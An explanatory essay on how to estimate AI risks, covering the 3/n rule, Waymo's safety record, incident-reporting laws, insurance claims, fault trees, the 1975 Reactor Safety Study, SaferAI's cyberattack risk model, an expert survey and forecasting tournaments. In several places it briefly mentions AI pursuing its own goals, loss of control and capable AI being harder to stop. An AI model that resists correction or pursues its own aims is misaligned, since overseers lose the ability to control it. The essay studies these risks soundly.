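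Suppose a company's agent has cleaned up 1,000 databases and never deleted the wrong data. Its error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. If customers then use the agent for a million clean-ups a year, it could wrongly delete data up to 3,000 times. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million clean-ups without an error.

The rule assumes that someone notices every error. If customers notice only half of the wrongful deletions, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future ones. If the 1,000 clean-ups involved ten customers, each with 100 nearly identical databases, the record may provide little more evidence than ten separate tests. The upper limit would then be about 26%. The formula 3/n gives 30% because it is accurate only when n is large. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts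 at zero when the company replaces the model.

### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for human drivers at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

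A record of this length with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate to within 20%, a company would need to record roughly 100 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

The self-driving car company Waymo has by far the best-known record. Mengesha and colleagues cite its announcements that it had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025 and over 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million around August 2026.

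RAND's figure assumes no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes every road death regardless of fault, so leaving out such crashes would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 275 million miles, that would be 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the American average of 1.3 in 2023. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because national figures spread a death in a two-car crash over both cars' miles, while here it is divided by Waymo's miles alone.

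Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

Such large differences are hard to explain away, though the figures have limits. Waymo's own staff did the study, and they had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo also chose where to operate, and a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence about driving on icy roads. Crash statistics also miss some of the harm a car can do. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a report that a Waymo obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

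Mengesha and colleagues report that crashes rose across the self-driving industry while the crash rate fell. American carmakers and operators reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage but no injuries. Over the same period, driverless mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

Companies must report crashes but don't have to publish their mileage, so it has to be estimated. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's mileage using its share of the industry. That share was 49% by one measure and 68% by another, so they took the average. The crash rate fell by about 20% if the share was 68%, and by more than half if it was 49%. It seems fairly certain that the rate fell, but the size of the drop depends on the actual mileage, which the companies know.

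### What better records would need

A good record starts with a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" A health regulator could ask, "Among drug orders that an AI system prepares in British hospitals, how many wrong doses reach a patient each year?" Writing the question before looking at the data settles which events to count and what to divide the count by.

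An analyst then estimates exposure and harm per use separately for two periods. The problem is "escalating" if both are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, although total harm may still grow. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use does more harm, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. The best evidence is a direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then expert opinion. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer.

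In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of failures rose by two-thirds.

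I would trust the direction more than the numbers.

The researchers applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. OpenAI measured those failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations, so the rates were probably lower in ordinary ones. A bad response also doesn't always lead to injury. Mengesha and colleagues themselves gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%.

Their method works worst for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't report how often they try and fail. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

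Mandatory reporting would improve the count of harmful events, but existing laws, which Sidhu and colleagues compare, are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

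California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will apply the same definition from 2027. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so a wrongful arrest like Angela Lipps's would not qualify. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so outside researchers may still have to rely on the news.

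Recording near misses would provide many more events to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other dangerous industries do so routinely. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a company that counts only its automatic alarms would miss many of its failures. Most importantly, companies would have to report exposure as well as harm. For instance, they would report how many drug orders their systems prepared or how many tasks allowed an agent to delete data.

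### What insurers know

Insurers can calculate claim rates because they know how many customers they cover and how many of them claim. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. It found two injury claims and nine property damage claims, compared with about 26 and 78 expected for human drivers. These figures don't depend on press attention or police reports. But Waymo took part in the study, and two injury claims are too few for a precise rate.

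Claims records leave out harm for which nobody is insured or legally responsible. A tenant who loses her home after a chatbot gives her the wrong deadline may never make a claim. Lawsuits can also take years, so losses from today's models may not appear in the records until companies have replaced those models. Insurers usually keep their detailed records private.

Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, which will make claims records harder to interpret. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI claims from general business liability cover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and 50 of them suffer an AI-related loss each year. If it excludes AI for 600 of the companies, it might pay only 20 such claims the next year, even though 50 companies still suffered a loss. Dividing the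 20 claims by the 400 companies still covered for AI gives the right rate, 5%, but only if the insurer did not single out its riskiest customers.

Insurers can cope with frequent losses if they are predictable and hit different customers at different times. They have more reason to fear a fault in one widely used model that produces thousands of claims on the same day, and a few years with few claims provide very little evidence about how likely that is. An insurer's decision to exclude AI errors from coverage therefore doesn't prove that such errors are frequent.

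## Estimating the likelihood of what has not yet happened

An insurer worried about a fault in one widely used model has hardly any past cases to count. It can estimate the probability by breaking the event into steps, some of which happen often enough to measure, or by asking experts and forecasters. Both methods produce precise-looking estimates that can be badly wrong.

### Following an error through its safeguards

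An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, with a probability on every branch. Suppose a hospital's AI system prepares 50 dangerous drug orders a year. A program that blocks doses above a limit fails to stop 10% of them, and a pharmacist who also checks every order misses 5%.

| | Safeguards fail independently | Safeguards fail on the same orders |
|---|---|---|
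| Dangerous orders a year | 50 | 50 |
| Orders that pass the dose limit | 5 | 5 |
| Orders that also pass the pharmacist | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one accident in a year | 22% | 92% |

If the safeguards fail independently, the hospital should expect 50 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.25 accidents a year, or one every four years. If accidents occur at random at this average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%.

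But perhaps the orders that get past the dose limit are also the hardest for the pharmacist to recognise. She might still miss 5% of all dangerous orders, or 2.5 a year, but all of those could be among the five that the limit let through. She would then miss half of those five, and the hospital would have ten times as many accidents as it would if the two safeguards failed independently. Testing each safeguard separately would give 10% and 5% in either case, so the hospital has to test the pharmacist on orders that have already passed the limit.

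A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough. For example, a patient receives a dangerous dose if the AI system orders it *and* the dose limit fails *and* the pharmacist misses the error. The limit fails if staff have switched it off *or* the patient's recorded weight is wrong. If the limit is off 4% of the time and the weight is wrong in 6% of dangerous orders, the limit fails about 10% of the time (1 − 0.96 × 0.94). Drawing the tree also helps to find causes that several failures share. The pharmacist reads the same record, so a wrong weight can mislead her too.

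A Bayesian network can include that link. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and it gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Suppose a wrong weight always defeats the limit, and the pharmacist misses 80% of the orders with a wrong weight but only 0.2% of the others. She still misses 5% overall, but the network gives 2.4 accidents a year.

The hospital can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. When the pharmacist misses an order, the probability that the weight was wrong rises from 6% to 96%. Checking patients' weights would therefore prevent far more accidents than hiring another pharmacist to read the same records.

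The disadvantage is that someone has to supply many probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, such as when attackers and defenders keep reacting to one another.

### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study. Serious reactor accidents had been too rare for his team to calculate their rate directly, but the team could find out how often pumps, valves and pipes failed and combine those figures to estimate it.

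The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It put the chance of an accident at any of 100 American reactors killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. It was certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. One difficulty was common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several systems. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned the cables of many safety systems. The commission withdrew its support for the overall risk estimate in January 1979.

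Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut the flow of cooling water. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human errors added more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators worried about most, though it had not predicted this particular accident. The team's ranking of the dangers was more useful than its estimate of the overall probability.

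By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, and at least five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima that year. Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implies fewer than one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, because his team studied two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. It also counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, though one tsunami caused them all. But an analyst who treated those three reactors as independent would have made the same mistake as the hospital that multiplied 10% by 5%.

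### A risk model for AI-assisted cyberattacks

In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI applied similar methods to cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Jackson and colleagues describe how its researchers built the models:

1. They chose representative attacks, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. They divided each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK.
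3. They used historical data to estimate the risk without AI.
4. They asked how much an AI system with a given score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, would change the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Some answers came from human experts and others from language models playing the part of experts.
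5. They represented each answer as a range of possible values. A computer picked a value from every range, calculated the yearly damage, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total.

The researchers estimated that AI increases the risk across the types of attack they modelled, though for different reasons. In some, AI mainly gave attackers new abilities. In others, it let them carry out more attacks in the same time or let less skilled people take part.

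Small effects can combine into a large one in such a model because it multiplies them. Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the expected damage rises to about $51 million a year.

Multiplying the four estimates also multiplies their errors. If each estimate could be anywhere from half to twice the true value, the result could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the true damage to 16 times as much. Usually some errors would cancel out, but they won't if one wrong belief about AI's abilities skews all four estimates in the same direction.

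### Why AI is harder to model than a reactor

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to identify the obstacles to reliable risk models for AI. Some of the team also built SaferAI's models, so they know those models' weaknesses firsthand.

Rasmussen's team could list most of the parts of a reactor and the ways they fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system. A risk model that covers only some of the possible attacks will usually underestimate the total risk. It can still help a company decide which defence to buy first, but the company shouldn't use it to declare that the risk is acceptably low.

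The evidence behind these estimates is also weak. A test score can show that an AI system is able to do something, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Records of past attacks seldom show whether AI was involved, and as more attackers use it, researchers will find it harder to estimate what those attackers could have done without it. Few people understand both AI and the attacks well enough to fill these gaps. Language models cost less to consult than experts, but using them means relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems.

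Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Adding these links takes work because five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Most models also describe an attack at a single moment, so they leave out defenders who notice it and attackers who change their method in response.

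The most serious obstacle is that nobody can check a model's final estimate, because the AI catastrophes it covers have not happened. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with decades of floods. Researchers can still check parts of a model against experiments. For example, the success rate with AI in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices was about a fifth of what experts and forecasters had predicted, so a risk model that relied on their predictions would have overestimated it.

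Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If three models give very different totals but all rank the same safeguard first, a hospital has a fairly good reason to choose that safeguard.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues, who used the five-level severity scale, asked experts for probabilities directly. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

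For every risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under two assumptions. In one, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
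| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The ranges in brackets account for how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts, but not for how wrong such experts may be as a group.

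Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. The experts may have cared about harm that the severity scale hardly measures, or may have worried more about risks outside their own field. AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems, also received low ratings, but many experts found that question unclear.

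The experts gave even the low-ranked risks a high probability of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards in place, they gave overreliance and "lack of capability or robustness", the category closest to machine error, each at least a 5% chance of causing one by 2030. Those figures seem high for a million deaths from doctors trusting bad advice or chatbots giving wrong answers.

The definition of catastrophe explains part of this. MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, says on its results page that the experts were supposed to use the highest level reached in any of ten areas of harm. A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, even if it builds up from many small losses. One expert doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. At the 2025 rate, losses from internet crime reported to the FBI would exceed $100 billion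 in five years, though only a small part of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they changed little, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study did not include this comparison.

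The safeguards reduced the highest probabilities by roughly 40–60%. This doesn't show which safeguards work, because the experts received only a brief description and each could imagine a different set. High estimates could also fall further than low ones.

The survey's respondents may be unusually worried. Some had nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Slattery says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the researchers aim to show which dangers deserve attention and do not claim to predict the future with certainty.

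### Do the experts' probabilities fit together?

If 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Without safeguards, 18 risks at 10% and six at 5% would give 89%. The experts didn't estimate the overall chance, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the separate figures.

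One problem is that a single event can belong to several categories. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, the attack would fit under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". It could also count under "competition" if a race between companies had led one of them to release the AI too early. If the 24 risks described only six separate catastrophes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 26%.

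Different catastrophes can also depend on the same condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes very powerful before people have adequate safeguards. If that happens, each of the 24 catastrophes has an independent 50% chance of occurring, and otherwise none can occur. Each then has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 10%.

The chance that at least one of the 24 happens could be anywhere from 5%, if they all happen together or not at all, to 100%, if they coincide as seldom as possible. So the experts' answers could be coherent, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how likely it is that some catastrophe will happen. The researchers would have had to ask about that separately.

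Another survey shows a clearer inconsistency. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen *because people could not control AI*, and their median was 10%, even though one route to an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The groups were large and chosen at random, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. A twofold difference between two such estimates may therefore mean very little.

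### How well do forecasters do?

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities that are later scored against what happened. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in these tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%.

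Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, far below the estimates from their own Delphi panel. These estimates don't directly contradict each other, because a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the tournament but only a million deaths or a $100 billion loss for the panel.

Forecasts of rare disasters take a long time to test. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over five years, and another gives it 10%. If none happens, the first person will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would favour the first by more than ten to one only after about 25 such periods, or 125 years, without a catastrophe.

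Questions about AI's abilities can be scored sooner, and the tournament's participants did poorly on them. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

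Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the harm it will cause. In the laboratory trial with novices, they greatly overestimated how much AI would help. A model can improve quickly on tests while people still struggle to use it for practical work.

Discussion doesn't reliably bring people's estimates closer together either. In 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks examining one another's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so someone quoting "the experts" on this risk could choose either group's figure.

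### When one event outweighs all the others

Even a complete record of past losses can be misleading if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events account for much of the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima, for example, caused most of the damage from all nuclear power plant accidents. Suppose one kind of AI error causes the following losses over a century, with no change in the technology.

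| Damage per event | Number of events | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| $20 million | 100 | $2 billion |
| $400 million | 10 | $4 billion |
| $8 billion | 1 | $8 billion |

The largest event causes more than half of the damage. But a company that kept records for only ten years would have about a 90% chance of missing it. It would typically record losses of about $0.7 billion for the decade, less than half the long-run average of $1.5 billion.

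The company could try to extend the pattern of smaller losses to larger ones. Suppose it has only seen losses of up to $10 million and wants to know how likely a $10 billion loss is. If events become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, a $10 billion loss is 1,000 times rarer than a $10 million one. If they become 30 times rarer, the $10 billion loss is 27,000 times rarer. A short record may fit both patterns about equally well.

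Some AI errors can harm only a limited number of people. A self-driving car that crashes, for example, endangers only the people in or near it. Errors in shared systems and institutions can harm many more. Australia's Robodebt scheme alone harmed far more people than all the known American wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition.

A very large failure may also work differently from a small one. If 400 hospitals lost a shared system on the same day, patients would have nowhere else to go, so far more than 400 times as many people could die as when one hospital loses it. Counting failures at single hospitals would not reveal this.

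### Why forecasts over decades are so uncertain

All these methods rely on evidence about current or recent AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that much more capable systems are close. All the update's contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow AI development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

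Their main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, may not justify such a precise timetable. Previously, even the member who expected such AI researchers soonest gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast has changed a lot and may well change again. But if the group is even roughly right, most AI systems used over the coming decades will be able to do things for which no accident records exist.

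More capable AI could make serious errors either more or less common. It may give fewer wrong answers and help people find faults before they cause harm. But people may trust it with more dangerous work and check it less, and it may be harder to stop if it pursues a wrong aim.

Even without a sudden leap in ability, differences in the assumed rate of improvement compound into very different forecasts. Suppose the use of AI doubles every year. If serious errors per use fall by 30% a year, the total number of errors grows by 40% a year, but if they fall by 60%, the total shrinks by 20% a year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about five after three years, about 270 after ten years, and more than 70,000 after 20 years.

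Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants favoured updating risk models on fixed dates and also whenever the evidence changes substantially, for example when a company releases a much more capable AI system. Such updates can keep a forecast for the next two or three years useful. But a forecast for 2046 mostly reflects its author's assumptions about how quickly AI, its uses and its safeguards will change.
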